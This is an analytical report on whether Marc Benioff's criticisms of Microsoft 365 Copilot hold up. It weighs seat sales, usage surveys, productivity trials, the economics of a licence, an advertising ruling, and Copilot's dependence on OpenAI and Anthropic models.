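Benioff's claim that customers "barely use" Copilot was probably close to the truth when he made it, but sales and use have grown a great deal since. The evidence is patchy because Microsoft published no sales figure for more than two years after launch, and it has mostly reported growth in daily use as multiples of numbers it hasn't given.

### What each figure counts

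Suppose a company pays for 1,000 Copilot seats. In a typical month, 600 of the employees with seats open Copilot at least once, including 200 who use it every working day. Microsoft could truthfully count this company as one customer, as it does in its Fortune 500 figure, or as 1,000 paid seats, 600 monthly users or 200 daily users. Benioff's claim is about the share of paid seats that are used, which in this example is 60% monthly and 20% daily.

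Some of Microsoft's user totals cover much more than the Copilot assistant Benioff was attacking. On a call in October 2025, Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users for its "family of Copilots", which includes GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). On the same call it reported 900 million monthly users of AI features in any Microsoft product, a figure repeated in Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026*. Three months later Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, so at most a tenth of the 150 million could have been paying users of the assistant.

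### Paid seats

Microsoft (2026) gave the 15 million figure on its January 2026 earnings call, twenty-six months after Copilot went on sale. It also reported over 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The 15 million excludes consumer subscriptions, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). It also excludes subscribers who use only Copilot Chat, a more limited chatbot that comes with Microsoft 365 at no extra charge.

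About one commercial subscriber in thirty had a paid Copilot seat (15 million of 450 million, or 3.3 per cent). The share had roughly doubled by July.

| Earnings call | Paid Copilot seats | Commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not disclosed | 446 million | Unknown |
| January 2026 | 15 million | Over 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | Over 20 million | About 457 million (estimate) | 4.4% |
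| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 464 million (estimate) | 6.5% |
| October 2026 | Not updated | 470 million | 6.4%, using July's Copilot seats |

The October 2025 subscriber total comes from *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). Microsoft gave no new total in July, so *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) estimated one by adding half a year's growth to January's figure. The April estimate is halfway between January's figure and the July estimate. The latest total comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

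The last row dips slightly because it compares an old seat count with a newer subscriber total. As Millward noted, Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers in October, so the dip doesn't mean that Copilot lost customers. A company may leave out a figure because it is disappointing, but Hood said on the same call that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated. That revenue includes GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot, so its growth doesn't show how many office seats Microsoft sold.

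The jump of about ten million seats between April and July may overstate demand for Copilot itself. Microsoft had just launched E7, a package that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing agents, and said that customers had bought millions of E7 seats within two months. If the Copilot total includes those seats, some of the new seats went to companies that mainly wanted the rest of the package.

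Disappointment is only one possible reason for Copilot's low share of 6.5 per cent. At the list price of $360 a year, giving Copilot to all 450 million subscribers would cost their employers $162 billion a year, about half of Microsoft's revenue. Many of those subscribers also have little use for it. Microsoft has said that its recent growth in subscribers came mainly from small businesses and frontline workers. Frontline workers include shop and warehouse staff, who may write few documents. A fairer comparison would leave such workers out, but Microsoft doesn't publish the breakdown needed to do so.

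Copilot had also been on sale for only fourteen months when Benioff spoke, and large companies often take longer than that to run a pilot, check security and find the money. This explanation is weaker for July 2026, when it had been on sale for thirty-two months and more than nine in ten subscribers still had no paid Copilot seat.

### Large deployments and cancellations

Accenture had more than 740,000 Copilot seats by April 2026, which Microsoft called its largest Copilot sale to date. That was nearly 4 per cent of all paid seats at the time. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and the accounting firm EY has deployed E7 to 400,000 employees. In October, Volkswagen announced plans for more than 330,000, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

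These cases show that some large employers think Copilot is worth paying for at the price they negotiated. Accenture's decision is less informative than its size suggests, because Accenture earns money by helping other companies install Microsoft's software, and using Copilot itself gives it experience it can sell. The same is true of EY, of KPMG, which is extending Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000, and of several of the IT services companies Microsoft has named, such as Infosys and Capgemini.

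Volkswagen, Bayer and Procter & Gamble have no such business to promote. NHS England is an even better example, because it ran a trial before deciding. When a customer tries a product and then buys far more of it, that is better evidence that the customer values it than a first purchase, which may only reflect a good sales presentation.

None of these announcements shows how many employees use their licences. Microsoft also chooses which customers to mention, and it has no reason to mention those that leave. Hood described the seats added in the spring of 2026 as a net figure, meaning new seats minus lost ones, so it doesn't show how many seats customers cancelled.

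A cancellation can reveal more than a purchase if the customer explains it, because a company that paid for Copilot, tried it and gave it up is a clear case of the disappointment Benioff described. But one such company is no more representative of millions of seats than Accenture is. The most useful figure would be the share of seats that customers renew when their contracts end.

### How much licence holders use it

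PwC, another accounting firm, had passed 200,000 Copilot seats and 30 million interactions in six months, according to Futurum Group. That is roughly 150 interactions per seat, or slightly more than one per working day. The true average would be higher if PwC was still handing out licences during those months. Many seats could also be idle, since the average would be the same if a fifth of the staff used Copilot six times a day and the rest never opened it. One or two requests a day is modest use of an assistant that is supposed to change how people work, but it is hard to call it barely any.

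Microsoft's own measures are more favorable but less clear. In July 2026 it said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams. This is hard to interpret without a definition of engagement. If it means the number of days a week that an active user opens the program, the comparison is impressive but leaves out everyone who never opens Copilot. Microsoft's statement that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year also leaves those people out if "user" means someone who is already active.

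Microsoft defined "high usage" as more than 80 per cent of a customer's user base being active in a given month. It said that the time customers took to reach this level had fallen from months to days. The threshold is high, but someone who asks Copilot a single question in a month counts as active. Microsoft did not say what proportion of its customers had reached it.

In October 2026, Satya Nadella said that daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter. He had just described the new Copilot as one product for businesses and consumers, so the increase may include people using it at home.

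A much worse figure comes from ccklay, a software vendor's blog, which says that companies were activating barely 10 per cent of the seats they had paid for. It attributes this to a Citi Research note cited by the Wall Street Journal. If the figure held for Copilot's customers in general, it would largely vindicate Benioff. But the claim is third-hand, and Citi may have been describing only a few clients in the middle of a rollout, so it deserves little weight on its own.

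### What people use when they have a choice

Benioff also said that people used Copilot only when they had no ChatGPT licence or something similar. Surveys support a milder claim, that more people choose ChatGPT and that Copilot does best where the employer chooses the tool.

In March 2026, Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). ChatGPT came first with 31 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini with 21 per cent and Microsoft Copilot with 11 per cent. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so the order is fairly secure. But the survey covered all adults, including retired people and others with no employer to buy them a licence, and the Copilot figure includes users of the free consumer version.

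A month earlier, the non-profit Pew Research Center had asked American adults which chatbots they ever use. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 per cent named ChatGPT and 17 per cent Copilot. Comparing the two surveys suggests that about 70 per cent of people who ever use ChatGPT had used it in the past week, against 65 per cent for Copilot. The questions and samples differ, so the five-point gap isn't meaningful. But if people who tried Copilot found it useless, its figure should be far lower than ChatGPT's. Copilot's bigger problem seems to be that fewer people start using it.

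Pew's results by age suggest that many people use Copilot because it came with their job. Use of ChatGPT falls steadily with age, from 61 per cent of adults under 30 to 19 per cent of those over 64. Use of Copilot is highest among those aged 30 to 49, at 22 per cent, and almost as high among those aged 50 to 64.

Companies' choices look quite different from individuals'. *The State of Enterprise AI*, based on a July 2026 survey by the polling company Morning Consult, found that 45 per cent of US businesses had approved Copilot or were actively using it. Gemini and ChatGPT were ahead, at 55 and 48 per cent, but Copilot led among businesses with at least 1,000 employees. These figures count companies, including any that had approved Copilot but weren't actively using it, so they can't show how many employees use it.

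Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* describes Copilot as becoming a default for people who don't actively choose between AI tools. Active use was rising among AI users with incomes below $50,000 and those without a college degree, and falling among richer and better-educated ones. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* reports that exposure at work raises use of Copilot, Gemini and Claude a lot, but hardly affects ChatGPT's popularity. Some of the preference for ChatGPT may be habit, since many office workers had already tried it at home before Microsoft began selling Copilot to their employers, according to a report quoted in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*.

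In a much larger survey by the market research firm Recon Analytics, the share of a panel of 150,000 US users who preferred Copilot fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini's share rose by 2.9 points, according to ccklay. Chance can't explain a fall of seven points in a panel that size, although the panel may not resemble the workforce. Microsoft had record sales of Copilot seats in the last three months of the same period. Both can be true, because the people who sign the contracts are mostly not the people who answered the survey, and Copilot can gain users while its share of a faster-growing market shrinks.

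The best test of Benioff's claim would be which product people choose when they have both Copilot and ChatGPT at work. Product Impact Pod's *Microsoft's Copilot Problem Isn't Adoption. It's Coerced Adoption* says that 76 per cent of such employees choose ChatGPT. A preference for ChatGPT is plausible given the other surveys, but the figure is only suggestive without the sample and the question behind it. Even if the figure is right, up to a quarter of these employees choose Copilot when ChatGPT is available, which is more than Benioff allowed.

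Surveys also depend on what people remember, a problem that logs of computer use avoid. DeskTime, which sells software that records how office workers spend their time, found that Gemini accounted for 14.38 per cent of the office time spent in AI tools so far in 2026 and Claude for 8.56 per cent. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) reports that both were rising while Copilot had stalled. Such logs may undercount Copilot, because time spent asking it to redraft a paragraph inside Word can be logged as time in Word.

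### January 2025 compared with 2026

When Benioff made his claim, few people used any chatbot at work. A Pew Research Center survey available by early 2025 found that 55 per cent of American workers rarely or never used one at work, and another 29 per cent hadn't heard of doing so. Only 16 per cent used one at least a few times a month. Many Copilot licences could therefore have gone unused even if Copilot was as good as its rivals.

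Microsoft's later statements suggest that few people used Copilot daily at the end of 2024. In January 2026 the company said that daily users had increased tenfold in a year. Copilot had 15 million paid seats by then, so even if every licence holder used it every day, it had at most about 1.5 million daily users a year earlier. The real number was probably well below that, since some of the seats must have been idle. The limit would be higher if Microsoft also counted people using the free Copilot Chat.

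The number of licences probably didn't grow tenfold over the same year. If it had, Microsoft would have sold only 1.5 million in Copilot's first fourteen months, yet it seems to have sold almost that many in the next three. Microsoft added about five million licences in the first quarter of 2026 and said this was 250 per cent more than it had added a year earlier, which implies about 1.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. If licences grew more slowly than daily users, the typical licence was used less when Benioff spoke than a year later.

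By the spring of 2026, Microsoft was adding about ten million Copilot seats a quarter, roughly seven times as many as in early 2025. Some of those seats came in packages and some went to consultancies, but customers that had found Copilot nearly useless would have had little reason to buy so many more.

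## Whether Copilot improves people's work

Benioff was largely right that Copilot had not transformed people's work by January 2025. In trials between 2023 and early 2025, it saved many users some time, mainly on emails, meeting notes and first drafts, and most of them liked it. The evidence that they got more or better work done is much weaker.

### Why studies of the same work can disagree

Surveys, computer logs and studies of output can produce different results about whether Copilot helps. Suppose a policy analyst normally takes two hours to write a briefing. Copilot gives her a draft almost at once, and she spends 80 minutes checking and rewriting it. A week later she tells a survey that Copilot saved her an hour, because the drafting felt easy and she has forgotten some of the corrections. Her computer's log shows 40 minutes less in Word. Her manager receives one briefing, as usual,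 but this one has a wrong figure in it, so a study of output would find slightly worse work.

People who report their own time savings have to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot, and they can't allow for errors they didn't notice. Logs don't depend on memory, but they only show where the time went. If the analyst spends her spare 40 minutes on another briefing, her employer gets more work, but if she goes for a walk, she may be happier without producing more. Output is closest to what an employer pays for, but it is hard to measure in an office, where the quality of a memo can matter more than the number written.

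### The randomised trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could then buy at most 300 Copilot licences. Firms that joined the trial agreed to assign at least 50 of these at random and to recruit at least two workers for each licence assigned this way. About half the workers got Copilot, and the rest carried on as before.

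Licences were assigned at random, so keener or more capable workers were no more likely to have one, and later differences between the groups can be attributed to Copilot. Both groups could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had.

The researchers used logs from Outlook, Teams and Word, starting at least four months before each firm gave out its licences and continuing for up to 24 weeks afterwards. They could not see what anyone wrote. The table gives the main results from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, per worker per week except in the last row.

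| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of having a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email in Outlook | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Working time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more | 4.0 hours more |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
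| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from start to completion of a shared document | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |

The effect of having a licence matters most to employers, because they pay for every licence, used or not. That effect was 1.3 hours a week, or about 16 minutes a day.

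The 3.6 hours is the estimated saving for people who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. The researchers calculated it by assuming that Copilot made no difference to anyone who used it less often. About 36 per cent of licence holders were regular users, and 1.3 hours divided by 0.36 is 3.6. If occasional users also saved time, the researchers counted those savings as the regular users', and the figure is too high. In a November 2025 revision of the paper, Dillon and colleagues instead gave a saving of two hours a week in the second half of the trial for the 80 per cent of licence holders who used Copilot. That averages about 1.6 hours across all licence holders.

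The trial may also overstate how much email time Copilot saves, because it counted an email session as continuing until someone had gone 15 minutes without reading a message. Someone who spends an hour writing a report but reads a message every ten minutes could be recorded as spending the whole hour on email. If Copilot summarises her inbox and she stops checking it, the trial would record an hour saved, when she had saved only a few minutes of reading. She would also be interrupted less, which may be worth more to her than those minutes.

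Copilot had much less effect on work that people do together. Workers used it most in Teams, but they spent just as long in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inboxes but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had just one close colleague with Copilot, so most had few people to coordinate such changes with. Results weren't clearly different for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole company has it, as Accenture now does.

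The results for documents are mixed. People who regularly used Word finished shared documents about a quarter sooner if they also used Copilot regularly, perhaps because it helped them keep up with colleagues' edits. They were no quicker with documents they wrote alone, and the number they completed did not clearly rise. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, found that workers with Copilot read other people's Word documents more often and created modestly more of their own, which would be an improvement only if the extra documents were needed.

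Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft, and the fourth was at Harvard Business School. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and the company reviewed the paper for privacy, though Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results. These ties are a reason for caution, but the lottery left little room to favour Copilot, and the paper reports several unflattering results. The average licence holder used Copilot in only 41 per cent of weeks, and one in ten never opened it. The firms had also volunteered to be early customers, which is a better reason than the Microsoft ties to expect flattering results.

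### The British government trials

Two British government studies tested Copilot in the last three months of 2024, just before Benioff's podcast, so they are good evidence about the product he was attacking. However, civil servants may not be typical of Salesforce's customers.

The larger study is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 12 public bodies gave licences to 20,000 employees. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day. They calculated that this would come to 13 working days a year.

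There was no comparison group, and the people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2 per cent of respondents had not used Copilot, whereas Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those unused licences saved no time, the average saving per licence was about 21 minutes a day. However, this may be too low, because everyone in the top band was counted as saving 60 minutes and some may have saved more.

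The survey is a fairly direct test of Benioff's wider claim that Microsoft had disappointed everybody. Respondents rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10, and 82 per cent said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. They were not paying for Copilot themselves, but their answers are still hard to reconcile with a product that had let down nearly all its users.

The other study comes from one of the 12 bodies in the larger trial, which makes the two easier to compare. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered 1,000 licences. The department gave about 70 per cent of these to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked everyone to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

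The department could analyse 300 diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. About 35 per cent of the volunteers returned one, compared with about 18 per cent of those picked at random. Among people who replied, volunteers were no more satisfied than those picked at random. Of all the diarists, 72 per cent were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1 per cent were dissatisfied. Most of the rest did not answer the question.

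The department also subtracted time that Copilot had wasted. If someone spent half an hour producing an image and then didn't use it, that counted as half an hour lost. Time spent on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot also counted as lost. After these adjustments, people saved an average of 1.3 hours each time they drafted a report or briefing, 0.7 hours on meeting notes and 0.2 hours on an email. They saved no time on presentations, and lost about half an hour each time they generated an image or scheduled a meeting.

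Multiplying each adjusted saving by the number of times the task appears in the diaries gives roughly 600 hours, or two hours per diary. That is about 25 minutes a working day, almost the same as in the larger trial. The figure would be nearly an hour a day without the adjustments for whether people said they used the result and whether they would have done the task anyway.

### The quality of the work

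The Department for Business and Trade also set 11 people short tasks, with and without Copilot. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5. One group analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the findings on a PowerPoint slide. The other compared two reports and summarised the comparison in an email.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
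|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 19 |
| Summary of reports | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 42 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one weak Excel user could have produced the spreadsheet result, and none of these scores is strong evidence about Copilot users in general. But the pattern is plausible. People using Copilot summarised text faster and better, but were slower and did worse in Excel. They finished the slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but it was much less accurate, though some of the errors may have begun in their spreadsheets.

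The spreadsheet result shows why relying on diaries alone is risky. Diarists thought that Copilot saved them two hours on a typical piece of data analysis, which the department adjusted to 0.6 hours. But the people in the test took longer and made more mistakes. They may have been doing a different kind of analysis, or the diarists may have overestimated how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

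The two methods' results are easier to reconcile for presentations. If a slide takes eight minutes less to make but is wrong, someone has to correct it or throw it away, which would explain why diarists saved no time on presentations.

Errors also limited how far people could trust Copilot with written work. Twenty-two per cent of diarists said it had given them false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43 per cent said it had not. The others were unsure, had not used Copilot or did not answer. Some who said no may have missed an error, since some interviewees admitted they didn't check every result. Staff in legal and policy jobs found Copilot less useful because small differences in wording mattered so much.

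### How time can be saved without higher productivity

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved was making staff more productive. Both this finding and the 26 minutes a day saved in the Government Digital Service's larger trial can be right, because people don't necessarily use the time they save to get more done. Some of the department's interviewees spent it on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. The Government Digital Service could not establish how its participants had spent the time they saved.

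The department also said that measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Its main evidence was that six colleagues without Copilot had not noticed the people with licences getting more done. But a colleague is unlikely to notice if someone finishes a briefing 25 minutes early and uses the time to improve it. The evaluation does not show that Copilot raised productivity, but it gives no good reason to think that Copilot failed to do so.

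Even satisfied users tended to describe modest benefits. One user with dyslexia told the department, "It's not revolutionary, it's not going to change how I do my work," but said Copilot had made writing reports easier and given them more confidence. Neurodivergent staff were somewhat more satisfied than others. Another user, who had a hearing disability, could take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. Copilot may have "transformed" work for a few people like these, but most users were getting help with routine writing.

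### Studies published in 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on the earlier British studies by comparing 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who didn't have it. The surveys took place in February and March 2025, so the study covers much the same product that Benioff criticised. After allowing for differences in job, grade, enthusiasm for AI and other factors, the researchers estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

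The 19 minutes may be an average across the eight tasks the department asked about, rather than a total for the day. The department found savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on writing emails, which alone add up to 51 minutes.

Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users rated theirs. But these were self-ratings, and users had volunteered for their licences or been nominated by a colleague. The researchers could adjust for how keen people said they were on AI, but not for everything that makes someone ask for a new tool. Some users they interviewed called Copilot helpful rather than transformative, which is close to what Benioff said his customers were telling him.

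Another study, *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), asked scientific and administrative staff at two points in time how useful they found Copilot. Both groups were positive from the start. The scientists' ratings rose significantly and caught up with those of the administrators, whose small rise could have been due to chance. This is mild evidence that Copilot's appeal does not depend on novelty, since ratings based on novelty should have fallen as staff got used to it, but it does not show that they worked any better.

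*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) uses logs from Copilot's chat feature to estimate that between 82 and 89 per cent of this use was for work, compared with 27 per cent for ChatGPT in earlier research. The logs don't show whether Copilot improved that work.

None of these studies measured how much the current version of Copilot improves people's output. The old results for Excel and PowerPoint are probably the least reliable, because Microsoft has since changed the models behind Copilot, partly to make it better at those tasks. The findings on meetings may be more reliable, because colleagues still have to agree to hold fewer meetings even if a better model writes more accurate summaries.

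### The advertising ruling

Microsoft blurred the difference between feeling productive and being productive when it advertised that 67 per cent of users said they were more productive over six weeks with Copilot, rising to 70 per cent over ten weeks and 75 per cent over more than ten. The National Advertising Division (2025), which monitors American advertising for the non-profit BBB National Programs, opened a case on its own initiative and closed it on 30 May 2025.

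The National Advertising Division found that Microsoft's study showed that users felt more productive, which made it a poor fit for an objective claim, according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025). It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or make its basis clear. A company choosing software would naturally take the advertised percentages as evidence that Copilot makes people more productive, even though Microsoft could reply that the advertisement only reported what users "say". Microsoft would have little reason to advertise the percentages otherwise.

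BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reported that Microsoft had adequate support for some of its claims about what Copilot can do, so the ruling was not a finding that Copilot doesn't work. The Division also recommended changes to claims about Business Chat, a Copilot feature, because Microsoft had not made clear how the feature differed from Copilot inside the Office programs. Microsoft agreed to follow the recommendations but disagreed with some of them, according to TweakTown's *Industry watchdog tells Microsoft it must change Copilot advertising relating to productivity*.

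Users' impressions are still some evidence, and the British trials relied on them too. The Government Digital Service told readers that the savings in its trial were self-reported and that they should consider other research on how reliable such figures are. Microsoft's advertisement needed a similar warning.

### Whether a licence pays for itself

Copilot can be worth buying even if only a small part of the time it saves becomes useful work. Suppose an employee costs her employer $40 an hour and works 225 days a year, and her licence costs $360 a year, the list price for Copilot alone. The hourly cost and working days are assumptions. If she saves 26 minutes a day, as in the British survey:

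26 minutes × 225 days = 97.5 hours a year

97.5 hours × $40 = $3,900 a year

That is nearly eleven times the price of the licence, but it assumes that she does something worth $40 an hour with every minute she saves. If she doesn't, the value is much lower.

| Share of saved time that becomes useful work | Value of that work | Gain or loss after paying for the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,900 | $3,540 gain |
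| 50% | $1,950 | $1,590 gain |
| 25% | $975 | $615 gain |
| 10% | $390 | $30 gain |
| 5% | $195 | $165 loss |

The employer breaks even if about 9 per cent of the time saved goes to useful work, which is less than two and a half minutes a day. The randomised trial's estimate of 1.3 hours saved a week is more cautious, because it comes from logs and includes licence holders who rarely used Copilot. At that rate, the saving over 45 working weeks is worth $2,340, and the break-even share rises to about 15 per cent.

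Employers pay for more than the licence. If Copilot's mistakes take up an hour of a colleague's time each month, that costs another $480 a year, more than the licence. In the example with 26 minutes saved a day, about 22 per cent of that time would then have to become useful work for the employer to break even. Training, which the Government Digital Service considered essential, also costs money. If half the staff never open Copilot, the employer pays $720 for each licence that someone uses.

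Most of the gain also doesn't show up in a company's accounts. Someone who saves 26 minutes a day is paid the same, so her employer only benefits if she produces more, does better work or lets it hire fewer people. In the British survey, 85 per cent of users agreed that Copilot was good value for their organisation, but a finance director who has paid for 10,000 licences and sees the same number of staff doing much the same work might well be disappointed. This could partly explain why Benioff heard complaints from executives, when most of the people in the British trials wanted to keep Copilot.

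## Whether Microsoft only repackages other companies' AI

Benioff was mostly right about who made Copilot's language model. In January 2025, the main model came from OpenAI. But Microsoft built nearly everything around it, including the search system that selects which company documents the model sees. Copilot now runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Salesforce depends on outside models in much the same way.

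### How Copilot handles a request

Suppose a manager opens an angry customer's email in Outlook and asks Copilot to draft a reply explaining why the order is late. Her request doesn't include the promised date or the reason for the delay, so Copilot has to find both before a model can write a useful reply. The table shows the steps in processing her request. It combines Microsoft's description with Sanfilippo's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* (2024), which he last updated three months before the podcast.

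| Step | What happens | Supplier in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The manager types her request in Outlook | Microsoft |
| Search | Copilot looks through emails, files and meetings that she has permission to open, and finds a message from the warehouse | Microsoft |
| Grounding | Copilot adds the customer's email and the warehouse's message to her request | Microsoft |
| Model | GPT-4 writes a reply from this material | OpenAI, with the model running in Microsoft's Azure |
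| Checks | Copilot runs security, privacy and content checks, searches again if necessary, and prepares any command for the application | Microsoft |
| Result | The draft appears in Outlook, where she can edit or discard it | Microsoft |

Copilot searched a company's Microsoft 365 data through a service called Microsoft Graph. It could also search the web with Bing, or use a plugin to query another company's software. In a 2024 guide to Copilot's handling of data, Microsoft said that it ran OpenAI's models on its own Azure service and did not send requests to OpenAI's public service. Azure screened both the request and the answer with separate AI models trained to recognise hateful, sexual or violent material.

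Microsoft supplied five of the six steps, but that count understates OpenAI's contribution. Without GPT-4 there would be no reply, and few companies could have built a substitute. The search also matters, because if Copilot misses the warehouse's message, even an excellent model can only write a vague apology or make up a reason.

If company information matters as much as Benioff says, Microsoft itself was supplying the more important part of Copilot, so "repackaged" is the wrong word for the product.

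Benioff's claim that customers preferred ChatGPT also suggests that the fault lay mostly with Microsoft's part of the product, since ChatGPT used OpenAI's models too. If people found ChatGPT much better than Copilot, the cause was probably Copilot's search, checks or design, though OpenAI may also have put newer models into ChatGPT first. In either case, using OpenAI's technology does not by itself explain Copilot's weakness.

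Benioff's criticism that Microsoft "dropped it into Excel" is fairer, because it concerns how well Microsoft fitted the model to the program. In a small test by the British trade department in late 2024, people analysing data in Excel were slower and less accurate with Copilot than without it.

### Microsoft's own models in January 2025

Microsoft was already making some AI models when Benioff spoke, but they had at most a minor role in Copilot. In *How Microsoft deploys foundation models*, an August post on Microsoft's own blog, Summers (2024) told customers that Copilot used a combination of models chosen to suit each feature. That combination could still have consisted entirely of OpenAI's models, some faster and some more capable.

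That December, Reuters reported that Microsoft was working to add its own and open-source models to Copilot, partly to make it cheaper and faster. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reportedly integrating non-OpenAI models into Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) named Phi-4, a small model Microsoft had just released, as one candidate. In Microsoft's own evaluation, Phi-4 beat a model five times its size on a mathematics test. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company used models from both OpenAI and Microsoft "depending on the product and experience". But the spokesperson said OpenAI remained its partner for the most advanced models.

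The claim that "they're not even making the AI themselves" was false of Microsoft as a company but close to true of Copilot. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may partly explain why Copilot relied so much on other companies' models. Under a revision to the contract in October 2025, Microsoft could "now" pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, alone or with other partners. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, says the revision freed Microsoft to build competing models.

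In May 2025, Benioff accused Microsoft of starting to run a "playbook" against OpenAI, according to CX Today's *Benioff Calls Copilot “Clippy 2.0”… Again, Says Slackbot Solves Customer Context Gaps*. He was referring to reports that Microsoft was building its own models to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the one he had made four months earlier, when he said that customers shouldn't take Microsoft seriously because it wasn't making its own AI.

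### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft has much more control over OpenAI's models than an ordinary reseller has. Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). Those rights cover the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the code for adapting the models. Microsoft also held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

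The two companies loosened the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap.

Microsoft can therefore run OpenAI's models in Copilot for little more than the cost of the computing, and it can also adapt them. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said it was building on OpenAI's technology to lower its costs. One example was Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes long reports, where Microsoft had matched how much the model reasons to the complexity of the request. Microsoft said this made Researcher faster and more accurate.

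### Paying Anthropic

Free access to OpenAI's models made it harder for Microsoft to justify paying for other companies' models. When Charles Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic to improve Copilot in the summer of 2025, Judson Althoff, Microsoft's commercial chief, objected to the price. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna later told The Information, according to Parekh.

Lamanna also thought it dangerous to design Copilot around a single supplier's models for too long, a practice he called "model monogamy". Engineers write instructions and checks to suit the way their current model behaves. For example, if a model tends to leave a column blank when the data is unclear, they may write software that treats blanks as warnings. A replacement that filled the column with a guess would then cause errors, even if it were better overall.

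Microsoft (2025) announced on 24 September 2025 that it was adding Anthropic's models to Copilot, starting with an option to use Claude in Researcher. Two months later, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

On 7 January 2026, a year after Benioff called Copilot repackaged OpenAI, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract and supervision. Microsoft switched Claude on by default in Copilot for most commercial customers, but customers in the European Union, the UK and a few neighbouring countries had to opt in.

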